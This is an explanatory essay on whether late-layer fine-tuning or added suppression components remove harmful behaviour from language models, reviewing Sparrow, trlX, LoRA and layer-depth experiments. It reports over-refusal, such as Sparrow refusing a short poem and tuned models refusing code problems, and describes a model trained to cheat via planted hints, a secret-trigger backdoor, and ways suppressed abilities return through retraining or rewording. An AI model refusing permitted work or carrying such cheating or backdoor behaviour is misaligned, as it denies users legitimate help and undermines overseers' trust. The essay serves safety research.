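# Late-layer fine-tuning and dedicated suppression components for removing harmful behaviour in language models

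## How a language model's layers produce and suppress harmful text

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, computing each fragment by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of processing stages called layers. Because these models learn from vast collections of human writing, they can produce abuse or dangerous instructions, and developers usually respond by training the whole model further. Late-layer fine-tuning retrains only the layers nearest the output. For example, reinforcement learning changed only the last 16 of the 80 layers in DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow. Another approach leaves the original model unchanged and adds a separate component that suppresses harmful output. SafeSwitch, for instance, has a second output stage that switches on for unsafe requests.

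Late-layer fine-tuning and dedicated suppression components both depend on a guess about the layers at which harmful behaviour can be stopped. Knowing what a layer does helps in judging that guess.

### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state (12,288 numbers in GPT-3). Each layer updates these hidden states.

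Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions, so that the state at the word "it" can take in something from the noun ten words earlier. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the MLP's usual job as transforming features and retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on:

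state after layer ℓ = state before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output

The final hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added. A late layer can counteract an early layer's contribution only by adding something that cancels or outweighs it.

The output head then multiplies the final state by a large matrix and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary, which may hold about 100,000 of them. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Leaving out a rescaling step, the whole ending is

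p(next token) = softmax(W_out · h_last)

where W_out is the output head and h_last the final hidden state. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the entire computation again. This loop gives a late change more leverage than it might seem to have. If the last layers turn an opening "Sure" into "Sorry", the early layers have a different text to continue on the next pass.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) suggests that late layers work on a choice of token that is already well advanced. The team trained small translators to read a likely next token from the intermediate state at each layer, in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Across roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the model's final choice was already the leading candidate rose from 20% to 35%. A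 long middle stretch of layers narrowed the candidates, and the last fifth mostly converted the chosen token into a form that the output head can read. The team used ordinary text and did not look at refusals, so this is only a rough guide.

### Fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, in small steps that reduce its error on examples or raise its reward. Fine-tuning continues this training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Developers can protect part of the model by freezing it, which means holding its weights fixed while the rest change.

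Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing all the original weights and training a small addition to some of them:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until training updates B. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank 4 adjusts 98,304.

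A developer can put LoRA adapters in every layer, only in the last few, or only in the middle, so LoRA is not necessarily a late-layer method. After training, the developer can add the adapter's update to W, so that the model runs at its original speed, and can later subtract it to recover the original model. This is convenient for engineering, but it is a concern for anyone who wants to remove a harmful ability, because subtracting the update would restore it.

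### Why the last layers looked promising

The simplest reason to train only the late layers is that it takes less memory and computation. The common optimiser Adam stores the weight, its gradient and two running averages for every weight being trained. At four bytes per number, a trained weight takes up 16 bytes and a frozen one takes up 4. For a model of about three billion weights, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) gives 48 gigabytes for full fine-tuning and about 12 for LoRA, not counting temporary results. By the same arithmetic, retraining a fifth of the weights would take about 19 gigabytes. Training only late layers also shortens the gradient calculation, which can stop at the lowest trained layer.

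There is also some evidence that training only a few late layers can work nearly as well as training the whole model. Hu and colleagues reproduce an earlier result for GPT-2 medium on a task that turns structured data into sentences. Training only the last two layers, about 7% of the weights, scored 68.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while training everything scored 68.2. LoRA scored 70.4 with far fewer trainable weights. This task strongly favours late layers, however, because it mostly concerns wording.

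The evidence is more mixed on whether freezing weights reduces side effects. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older language model, learned several tasks one after another. It lost 19.9 points on the earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But its average accuracy at the end was also lower with LoRA (59.5% against 64.5%), so it forgot less partly because it had learned less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports experiments on GPT-2 in which full fine-tuning, with a low enough learning rate, beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting, so freezing weights may be just one of several ways to keep a change small.

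Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at mathematics or code, a side effect called the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but less accurate, whereas rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. LoRA had no such advantage in preserving ordinary instruction following. One likely reason such a small change can be enough is that refusal depends heavily on a compact internal feature, though Barez and colleagues caution that a model may not represent refusal through such a feature alone.

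*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that "suppression neurons", which lower the probabilities of certain tokens, were densest in the final layers of every model examined. This suggests that late layers could be a natural place to train in new suppression. However, the finding did not concern harmful content specifically, and these neurons may mainly lower the scores of invalid tokens or reduce overconfidence in predictions.

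### The precedent in image classifiers

The best-known success of last-layer retraining predates most of the safety work and comes largely from image recognition. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that had learned a shortcut in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In the Waterbirds dataset, land birds usually appear over land and water birds over water, so a network trained on it relies on the background and does badly on the exceptions. The smallest group of exceptions has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

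To fix this, they replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group, and kept all the layers below it frozen. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
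| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The two text tasks, which used BERT, improved less than the two image tasks, and every average fell somewhat. The retraining took only minutes on one graphics processor, even at the scale of a million images.

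Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds that always matched their backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% when the team replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer put too much weight on the backgrounds. Retraining that layer worked because it only had to reweight features the network had already learned.

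*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) still describes the method as effective. It attributes the gains of later variants, which don't use group labels, mainly to an implicit balancing of groups in the retraining data, so the results depend a good deal on having the right examples.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of an image network at a time, froze the rest, and compared which block helped most when the data changed. Training the first block worked best for blurred or noisy images. A middle block worked best when familiar classes contained new subgroups, such as different vegetables under "vegetable". The last layer worked best when the images stayed the same but the correct answers changed, for example when the team reversed the order of the labels 0 to 9.

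Within a single model design, results could differ greatly depending on which layers were trained. On satellite photographs, training the last three blocks of one model reached 44.9%, against 38.9% for training everything. On medical images from different hospitals, training the last three blocks reached 87.5%, the lowest of the trained versions, while training only the first layer reached 95.6%. Lee and colleagues add that freezing layers helps because new data are scarce. With plenty of data, training more of the network is better.

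By analogy with classifiers, fine-tuning the late layers should be enough when a language model represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway, because only the step from recognition to response is wrong. It should help much less when odd phrasing keeps the model from detecting the harm, because the late layers then don't receive the information they need. This prediction can be tested, though the analogy is loose because a classifier gives one answer while a chatbot writes hundreds of tokens.

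### A refusal made of two numbers

Kirichenko's retrained networks did well because the layers underneath kept all their features. This is a concern for safety because they included the background features that had caused the errors.

Take a toy model with two possible tokens, "comply" and "refuse", and a hidden state of two numbers that the output head uses directly as scores. A harmful request arrives and the state before the last layer is (2, 1). If the last layer adds nothing, the chance of refusal is

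e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 27%

Now fine-tune only the last layer, until it adds (−3, +1) for this request. The final state becomes (−1, 2), and the chance of refusal is

e² / (e⁻¹ + e²) = 7.39 / 7.76 ≈ 95%

The model's outputs no longer appear harmful, but the state just before the last layer is still (2, 1), and anyone with access to the model's internals can read it.

This is suppression, because the harmful output has become unlikely but the computation that could produce it remains. Removal would mean destroying that computation, or the knowledge it needs. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), treating the two as interchangeable leads to confusion about what a method can achieve, including whether it can satisfy a law. Removal is also much harder. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, it often requires changing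 all of a model's parameters and is difficult to guarantee. Suppression can instead act on the input, the hidden state or the output scores. It may well be enough for a chatbot that people can reach only through a company's website, but it offers much less protection once anyone can download the weights and change them.

### Four questions to ask of any fix

In the toy model, compliance with harmful requests drops from 73% to 5%. At that rate, twenty independent tries are still more likely than not to produce at least one compliant answer. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The hint then led it to answer wrongly on 70.3% of the questions it otherwise got right. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of honest reasoning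 reduced this to 5.9%.

Suppressing harmful text can also affect harmless use. Suppose a request for a soup recipe produces the state (4, 0), with a 2% chance of refusal. If the last layer adds the same (−3, +1), the state becomes (1, 1) and the model refuses half the time, which is called over-refusal. A real layer computes its addition from the state it receives, so it can treat the soup request differently, but this has to be tested. Measuring harm alone can be badly misleading. When He and colleagues used a cruder method on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, training it to make the cheating answers less likely, the cheating rate fell to 0.6%. Accuracy on questions with a hint fell to 0.7%, because the method had destroyed the model's ability to give coherent answers.

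Later training and unfamiliar prompts can both weaken the effect. The toy update moved the balance between the two scores by four points. If further training undoes three quarters of that shift, the chance of refusal drops to 50%. Rewording the prompt so that the earlier state becomes (6, 1) leaves the update intact but still lowers the chance of refusal to 27%. When He et al. trained their repaired GPT-OSS-20B on another 2,000 examples of the old cheating, its cheating rate rose from 5.9% back to 35.5%. Training on 6,000 unrelated, cheating-free reasoning examples still raised it to 11.1%. Durability depends partly on the repair method. When the team also trained the model to recover from half-finished cheating answers, the rate started at 2.0% and rose to 21.8% after the cheating examples and 4.1% after the unrelated ones.

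The underlying ability plainly remains in the toy model. Real models need more than one kind of test, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Both refused all 159 test questions. They were then asked to judge lists of candidate answers yes or no. When a list contained the true answer, they picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unmodified model. The 91% slightly overstates how much they still knew, because a smaller model wrote the lists and its most frequent suggestion was correct about as often across all 159 facts.

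In a second experiment, whose results are harder to dismiss, Proud and Fram scrambled hidden states at layer 27 in models including the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. The edited models' accuracy at ranking the correct completion of a fact fell sharply, to between 47% and 60%, but the yes-or-no test still recovered every fact examined. Programming skill was almost as easy to restore. In five runs, Proud and Fram edited a single early layer until Qwen3-8B lost about half its ability to write working Perl, with little measured damage to other languages. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost ability in every run.

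## Sparrow: reinforcement learning on the last 16 of 80 layers

Sparrow is a dialogue agent that DeepMind built to answer questions, look up evidence on the web and follow a set of written rules (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). DeepMind trained it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and kept the first 64 layers frozen. The baseline was Chinchilla prompted with a hand-written sample conversation in which the assistant is polite and declines to give medical advice.

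### Rules and reward models

The team wrote 23 rules in plain language, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Other rules prohibited the agent from claiming a human identity, giving financial advice or repeating itself. Paid participants then picked the best of several replies. In a separate task, they received one rule, tried to get the agent to break it in conversation, and recorded whether they had succeeded. This second task produced 14,576 conversations.

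People can't rate every reply during reinforcement learning, so the team trained copies of Chinchilla to predict the ratings. These copies are called reward models. The preference model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they match people's choices under the formula

P(people choose reply b) = e^(r_b) / (sum of e^(r_i) over all the replies on offer)

This is softmax applied to whole replies rather than tokens. The rule model instead reads a conversation together with one rule and estimates the probability that the agent broke that rule.

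Asking about specific rules improved detection. The rule model scored 0.85 at spotting conversations with a violation, while a classifier trained only on a general "unsafe" label scored 0.77. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why the first 64 layers stayed frozen

Reinforcement learning needed five models in memory at once: the policy being trained, an unchanged "teacher" for comparison, two preference models and the rule model. Five full copies would have had 400 layers in total. DeepMind trained only the last 16 layers of each model, so all five could share the 64 frozen layers, which reduced the total to 64 + 5 × 16 = 144. Glaese and colleagues call this a "hydra" model. Sharing the frozen layers saves memory beyond what freezing them already saves.

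Saving memory is the only reason given for freezing Sparrow's first 64 layers. The approach came from two earlier DeepMind projects on Gopher, an 80-layer model with 280 billion parameters. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) froze 64 layers when training a model to provoke bad answers from another model. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) froze 48. Both also give memory as the reason. Since the same split was used to train an attacker, it probably wasn't based on a theory about where safety sits in the network.

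### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Sparrow's reinforcement learning started from a version of Chinchilla that the team had fine-tuned to imitate replies that people preferred and that broke no rule. In each round, the policy wrote one reply, the reward models scored it, and the advantage actor-critic algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. The conversations came from Reddit questions, participants' chats (including hostile ones) and awkward questions that Chinchilla had generated. Sparrow also played the user's part, so its statements became the openings of later conversations.

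The reward for a reply was roughly

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

with the preference and rule scores rescaled to comparable ranges. Left to itself, this kind of training can collapse into one reply that the reward models happen to like. The team therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the teacher, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

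KL = sum over tokens of π(token) × ln(π(token) / π₀(token))

Here π is the policy's probability for a token and π₀ is the teacher's. The penalty had a weight of 0.2. In the toy model of the previous section, raising the chance of refusal from 27% to 95% gives a KL of about 1.1, so the weighted penalty would be about 0.2. This is small compared with a preference score that has a standard deviation of 1. The policy can therefore change sharply at one token, such as the first word of a refusal, without a large penalty, but the penalty adds up if the policy drifts at every token.

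Sparrow's training used a KL penalty to limit how far the outputs moved, and froze all but the last 16 layers so that only those could be updated. Because it used both, its results can't show how much freezing contributed to limiting the change in outputs.

### Picking the best of eight replies

The finished agent didn't simply send its first reply. At each turn it wrote four replies without searching and four based on search results, and the reward models picked one. This is called reranking, and the formula was

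score = e^R / (e^R + e^A) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where R is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score, and each p is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

The second factor only slightly lowers the score of a reply that probably breaks one rule. Suppose a reply has a 10% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22. The factor is then 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. If people like the reply a little more than average (R one point above A), its score is 0.73 × 0.90 ≈ 0.66. A reply of average appeal that is certain to follow all 23 rules scores lower, at 0.50.

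Reranking leaves the model that generates the replies unchanged, so it is closer to a separate suppression component than to fine-tuning. The reranker still shares most of its layers with that model, as some later blocking classifiers do.

### How often Sparrow broke its rules

When participants tried to make the finished agent break a given rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that the original prompted model broke rules roughly three times as often, or in about a quarter of conversations. This is a large drop, but it was measured on 18 of the rules, using attacks that people typed by hand. Nobody ran an automated search for prompts that would defeat the training.

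The improvement was also uneven, and Sparrow did no better on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. In one conversation it used a legal website to tell a participant how to sue over a slap. Glaese and colleagues suggest this happened because web searches often turned up convincing support for rule-breaking answers, and because they had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, since medical advice had more ratings (1,168) than financial advice (1,013), which isn't among the failures.

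A violation rate also misses any harm that the rules don't mention. Among 566 conversations in which participants looked for harm of any kind, the team found 19 with harms outside the specific rules. Five of these contained advice on killing or poisoning people.

### Separating training from reranking

The 8% figure is for supervised training, reinforcement learning and reranking combined. Supervised training and reinforcement learning each gave a lower violation rate than the prompt alone. The cleanest evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning comes from runs that applied it directly to Chinchilla, without supervised training, web search or reranking. Rewarding only preference made the replies more popular but also made the model break more rules. Adding either hostile conversations or the rule reward to the training reduced violations. Using both gave the lowest rate, and people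 still clearly preferred the replies to the baseline's.

So reinforcement learning on these 16 layers could push rule-breaking up or down. The reward and the training conversations decided the direction.

The comparison is more complete for the quality of evidence. The table covers replies that included evidence and gives the share that raters found both plausible and supported by that evidence.

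| Model | Little or no reranking | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised training | 57% | 76% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to four points. With reranking among eight replies, reinforcement learning added only two points to supervised training, which could be chance. Reranking added 19 points to the supervised model and 10 to the reinforcement-trained one. The prompted model's 70% slightly overstates its performance, because it offered evidence for only 70% of the questions that needed it, compared with at least 84% for the other entries. These results don't show how much reranking reduced rule-breaking, but they are a good reason not to credit all of Sparrow's improvement to its retrained layers.

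### Social bias went up

A rule against stereotypes applies to individual statements, so a model can obey it in every conversation and still lean towards stereotypes on average. Glaese and colleagues therefore measured this bias separately. Their bias score runs from −1 (every answer goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every answer reinforces it). On Winogender, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On Winobias, a similar test, the prompted and reinforcement-trained models were both about 36 points more accurate on the harder questions when the right answer fitted the stereotype.

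The clearest change was on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of its questions can't be answered from the information given, so the right response is "I don't know". The average bias score on these rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Accuracy fell from 87% to 65%, because the trained model was much less likely to give that response.

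For these questions, the score is the error rate multiplied by the skew of the answers. The error rate rose from 13% to 35%, while the implied skew fell from roughly 0.4 to 0.3. The model seems to have become more biased mainly because it guessed more often, and its guesses still favoured stereotypes. It may have guessed because people had rewarded helpful answers.

General ability was better preserved, with no significant change in scores on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. But Sparrow refused to write a short rhyming poem about AI, replying that it was a computer program that could only answer questions. Glaese and colleagues present this as training removing a capability. A refusal can't establish that, and suppression is more likely because training left four fifths of the layers unchanged.

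### What the experiment left open

Sparrow shows that training the last 16 of a large model's 80 layers can change its behaviour substantially. It doesn't show whether those were the right layers to train, because no run trained all 80 layers, or 16 from the middle, with the same data and rewards. Later experiments made such comparisons on other models.

The team also did not check whether the harmful behaviour was gone or only hidden. They report no attempt to read harmful content from Sparrow's hidden states, or to train it further to see how quickly the old behaviour would return. Training had left the first 64 layers unchanged, so everything they had learned was still there, and anyone with the weights could have restored the original Chinchilla by putting its last 16 layers back. DeepMind presented Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept, so this was not a pressing worry in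 2022.

### The same habit in open-source training

Other developers adopted late-layer training to save memory. The best example is trlX, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. Its documentation, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, lists the number of unfrozen layers, along with batch size and text length, among the settings to lower when a graphics card runs out of memory. It doesn't mention safety as a reason for freezing layers.

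By default, trlX trained only the last two layers. The research group EleutherAI used this setting to train GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, to write negative film reviews, which shows that the method can be used for very different goals. After the words "This movie was really", the original model gave "good" and "bad" almost equal scores, while the trained one made "bad" about 7.5 times as likely as "good". The difference between the two words' internal scores was the same in both models until the last two layers. Copying the activity of only two attention heads from the trained model into the original made it choose "bad" as well. This demonstrates a late, local change, but only for a single prompt and a choice between two adjectives.

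Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, credit the shared-layer design to Sparrow and extend it by varying the number of frozen layers. They trained models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a simple sentiment task. They could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward, which saved nearly 50% of the memory for larger models. Training only the last two layers gave worse results, especially in the larger models. Havrilla and colleagues guess that large models learn most of the complicated features for a task in their middle layers, and that the later layers make small adjustments.

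On harder tasks, freezing layers also kept the trained model closer to the original, and in some cases it led to a higher reward than training every layer. This supports freezing as a way to restrain training, but it doesn't show that the late layers are the best ones to train. The experiment always froze the bottom layers, so it varied how many layers were trained but never compared equal-sized blocks at different depths. A rank-1 LoRA adapter spread across every layer also reached the maximum reward on the sentiment task, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it trained only 0.03% of the weights.

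## Early, middle or late layers: three experiments that compare depths

Neither the Sparrow project nor the trlX experiments trained equal-sized blocks of layers at different depths. Three later papers compared early, middle and late layers directly, and each concluded that the middle layers matter most. Only one of them trained anything at the different depths. The other two copied weights or hidden states from a tuned model into an untuned one, which can give a different result from training.

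### Training 16 layers at three depths

Xue and Mirzasoleiman, whose rank-1 adapters largely avoided the safety tax, trained on DirectRefusal. This dataset pairs each harmful request with a one-line thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. To compare depths, they put rank-1 LoRA adapters on 16 of the 48 layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at a time: layers 5–20 (early), 17–32 (middle) or 25–40 (late).

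They measured safety by giving the model the 310 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark and having another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judge the answers. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), averaging accuracy over eight attempts at each question. They saved the model after each of ten passes through the training data and, for each range of layers, kept the versions that no other version beat on both safety and reasoning.

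Adapters in the middle layers gave the best balance. They did as well as adapters placed in every layer on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on the programming problems. The early and late ranges were both noticeably worse. The paper shows these results only as points on a plot, so the gap is hard to quantify.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed that fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming problems unless the test software wrote the beginning of the answer for them. Some of the measured "safety tax" on code was therefore over-refusal, so a worse balance doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the ability to reason.

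The ranges also overlap a good deal. Half of the "late" layers (25–32) are also in the middle range, and none of the three ranges includes the last eight layers. Sparrow's last fifth would correspond to roughly layers 39–48 of this model, so the experiment included little of the equivalent of what DeepMind trained. It is decent evidence against moving the adapters from the middle to somewhat later layers, but it can't rule out training the last ones.

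Xue and Mirzasoleiman also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, because they think jailbreaks call for other defences, such as input filters. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether refusals trained into the middle layers withstand attack better than refusals trained into the late layers.

### How small the change can be

The same paper tested how many independent directions of change the training needs. A matrix acts more strongly in some directions than in others, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure these strengths from largest to smallest. The "stable rank" is a rough count of the directions that matter:

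stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Full fine-tuning of the 14B model produced changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. A rank-1 adapter, which has a stable rank of 1, nevertheless gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME, and close to the best on GPQA.

Adapters on the MLPs alone worked about as well as adapters on both the MLPs and attention. In this model each MLP has three matrices:

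MLP(h) = W_down (s(W_gate h) × W_up h)

The gate and up matrices each expand the hidden state into a longer vector. The MLP passes the gate's vector through a smooth function and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The down matrix then shrinks the product back to the original length. Training only the up matrices matched training all three on most tests and beat it on the programming problems. Training only the gate or only the down matrices was worse. The depth comparison used adapters on the up matrices alone, so its result may not hold for adapters on attention or for full fine-tuning.

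To explain why a low rank helps, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a much simpler system, a single matrix that has learned one task and then learns another. Suppose the new task needs a change of rank r₀ and the developer allows a larger rank r. Leaving out small terms, they proved that

damage to the old task ≤ C × (r − r₀) / D

where C is the average squared size of the old task's correct answers and D is the stable rank of the old task's matrix. With three ranks more than necessary, the damage is at most 2.5% of C if D is 118.5, and at most 19% if D is 15.5. (Both values of D come from their simulations.) If mathematical reasoning uses many directions and ordinary instruction following uses few, this would explain why LoRA protected the first better than the second. But a system with only one matrix has no depth, so the theory can't explain why the middle layers did best.

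A separate training comparison also favours layers before the end of the network. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, measured how much the hidden states change between neighbouring layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, they changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15. The researchers trained only the five layers with the largest changes, or only the five with the smallest. Over the first 50 training steps, the layers with the largest changes learned faster and came close to full fine-tuning. The tasks were general instructions and science questions, so this shows where a model adapts easily rather than where it learns to refuse.

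Liu and colleagues also trained the model to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. With every layer trainable, 35.0% of its answers got the worst harmfulness score. Freezing the five low-shift layers lowered this to 17.7%, and freezing the five high-shift layers instead lowered it to 9.0%. The effect therefore depended on which layers were frozen as well as how many.

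### Copying weights from a safety-trained model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a similar model without that training. If the hybrid started refusing, the copied weights must have carried some of the refusal behaviour.

The experiment used two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and the recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers. In the Llama pair, the donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft and the recipient was Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers. The Llama comparison is less controlled because the donor came from the "instruct" version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the recipient was the base version, the two models also differ in ordinary instruction training.

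The team kept only harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, up to 30 from each of three benchmarks. They later repeated the experiment on the Qwen pair with 100 new prompts chosen in the same way. The table gives the number of refusals on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair (out of 30 each) | Qwen pair (out of 100) | Llama pair (out of 30 each) |
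|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 24 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 44 | 0, 2, 0 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 8 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 61 | 21, 4, 17 |

The last five layers did far worse than the full set of MLP weights, but this isn't a fair test of depth because the MLP copy covers every layer and MLPs hold most of the weights in these models. Comparing the last five layers with five from elsewhere is fairer. In the Qwen pair, the middle five did better than the last five on two of the small benchmarks and tied on the third. With 100 prompts, all three groups tied at 8. In the Llama pair, almost no group of five layers had any effect.

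The comparison of halves gives even less support for a simple rule about depth, because the better half to intervene on differed between the two pairs. In the Qwen pair, the second half was clearly ahead on AdvBench (18 to 10), about level on the other two benchmarks, and well ahead on the larger set (44 to 24). In the Llama pair, nearly all the effect came from the first half.

Zong and colleagues base their case for the middle layers mainly on a finer test, in which they copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers. They used a greedy search, first copying the block that restored the most refusals, then repeatedly adding whichever remaining block helped most until they had copied them all. Layers 8–11 (counting from zero) came first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and benchmark.

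Ties and a narrow lead weaken this agreement. On SGXSTest, five of the Qwen pair's seven blocks tied at three refusals, and no block in the Llama pair produced any. The team broke these ties by counting answers that were safe but not explicit refusals. In the 100-prompt repeat, the middle block (layers 8–11) restored 13 refusals, layers 20–23 restored 11, and the last four layers restored 7. Layers 8–11 are only loosely "middle", since they end before the halfway point in both pairs.

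*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) puts the sensitive point slightly later. It scaled the weights of one layer at a time, from the 11th to the last, and counted refusals on prompts designed to reveal over-refusal. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5. The search skipped the first ten layers on the assumption that they aren't sensitive to safety, so it couldn't have found a sensitive point there.

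Copying more weights sometimes reduced refusal. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen hybrid refused 24 of 30 prompts with six MLP blocks and 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest, the Llama hybrid's refusals fell from 8 to 4 when the number of copied blocks rose from six to seven, out of a possible eight. Some of this may be chance, since the samples are small and the models' outputs were partly random. With 100 prompts, the drop was only from 64 to 61.

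Refusals of harmless requests also transferred. The team gave the Qwen hybrid 100 harmless prompts picked to provoke this error. It refused 33 with all the MLP weights copied, while the second-half hybrid refused 7.

### Why copying a layer differs from training it

During safety training, a late layer learns to process the hidden states from that model's middle layers. If it is transplanted into another model, it receives hidden states from different middle layers, so it may not work as it did before, even if it was important in the original model.

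Suppose a middle layer of the toy model from the first section adds a third number, a "harm flag", to the hidden state. For a harmful request, the safety-trained model sets the flag to 1, and its last layer adds −3 × flag to the "comply" score and +1 × flag to the "refuse" score. The "comply" score falls from 2 to −1 and the "refuse" score rises from 1 to 2, which raises the chance of refusal from 27% to 95%.

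In the untrained model, the flag is only 0.1 for the same request. A last layer copied from the safety-trained model adds (−0.3, +0.1), which raises the chance of refusal to only 35%. Training the last layer in place could instead make it ten times as sensitive to the flag, so it adds the full (−3, +1) and the model refuses 95% of the time.

Training late layers can work from a weak signal, but the greater sensitivity brings some risk of over-refusal. If a harmless request has scores of (4, 0) and a flag of 0.05, the retrained layer changes the scores to (2.5, 0.5), which raises the chance of a wrong refusal from 2% to 12%.

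Transplanting the middle layer would also fail in this example, because it would set the flag to 1 but the untrained last layer would not use the flag. A low score for a copied part is therefore poor evidence that the part is unimportant or that training it would achieve little.

The transplant results show some of this dependence between layers. In the 100-prompt test, the MLP weights of layers 16–19 restored between 4 and 7 refusals on their own. Added to layers 8–11, they raised the total from 13 to 29, a gain of 16. (The search picked this block because it gave the biggest gain, so the true effect is probably a little smaller.)

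There is also evidence that models have something like a weak internal signal for harmful prompts before safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the models' hidden states. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who fine-tuned image networks.) The probes scored 0.91 to 0.94 (0.5 is chance) on three models without safety training and 0.95 to 0.98 on the safety-trained versions. Much of this performance may come from vocabulary, because a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84. Even so, late layers in a model without safety training probably receive enough information to learn some kind of refusal.

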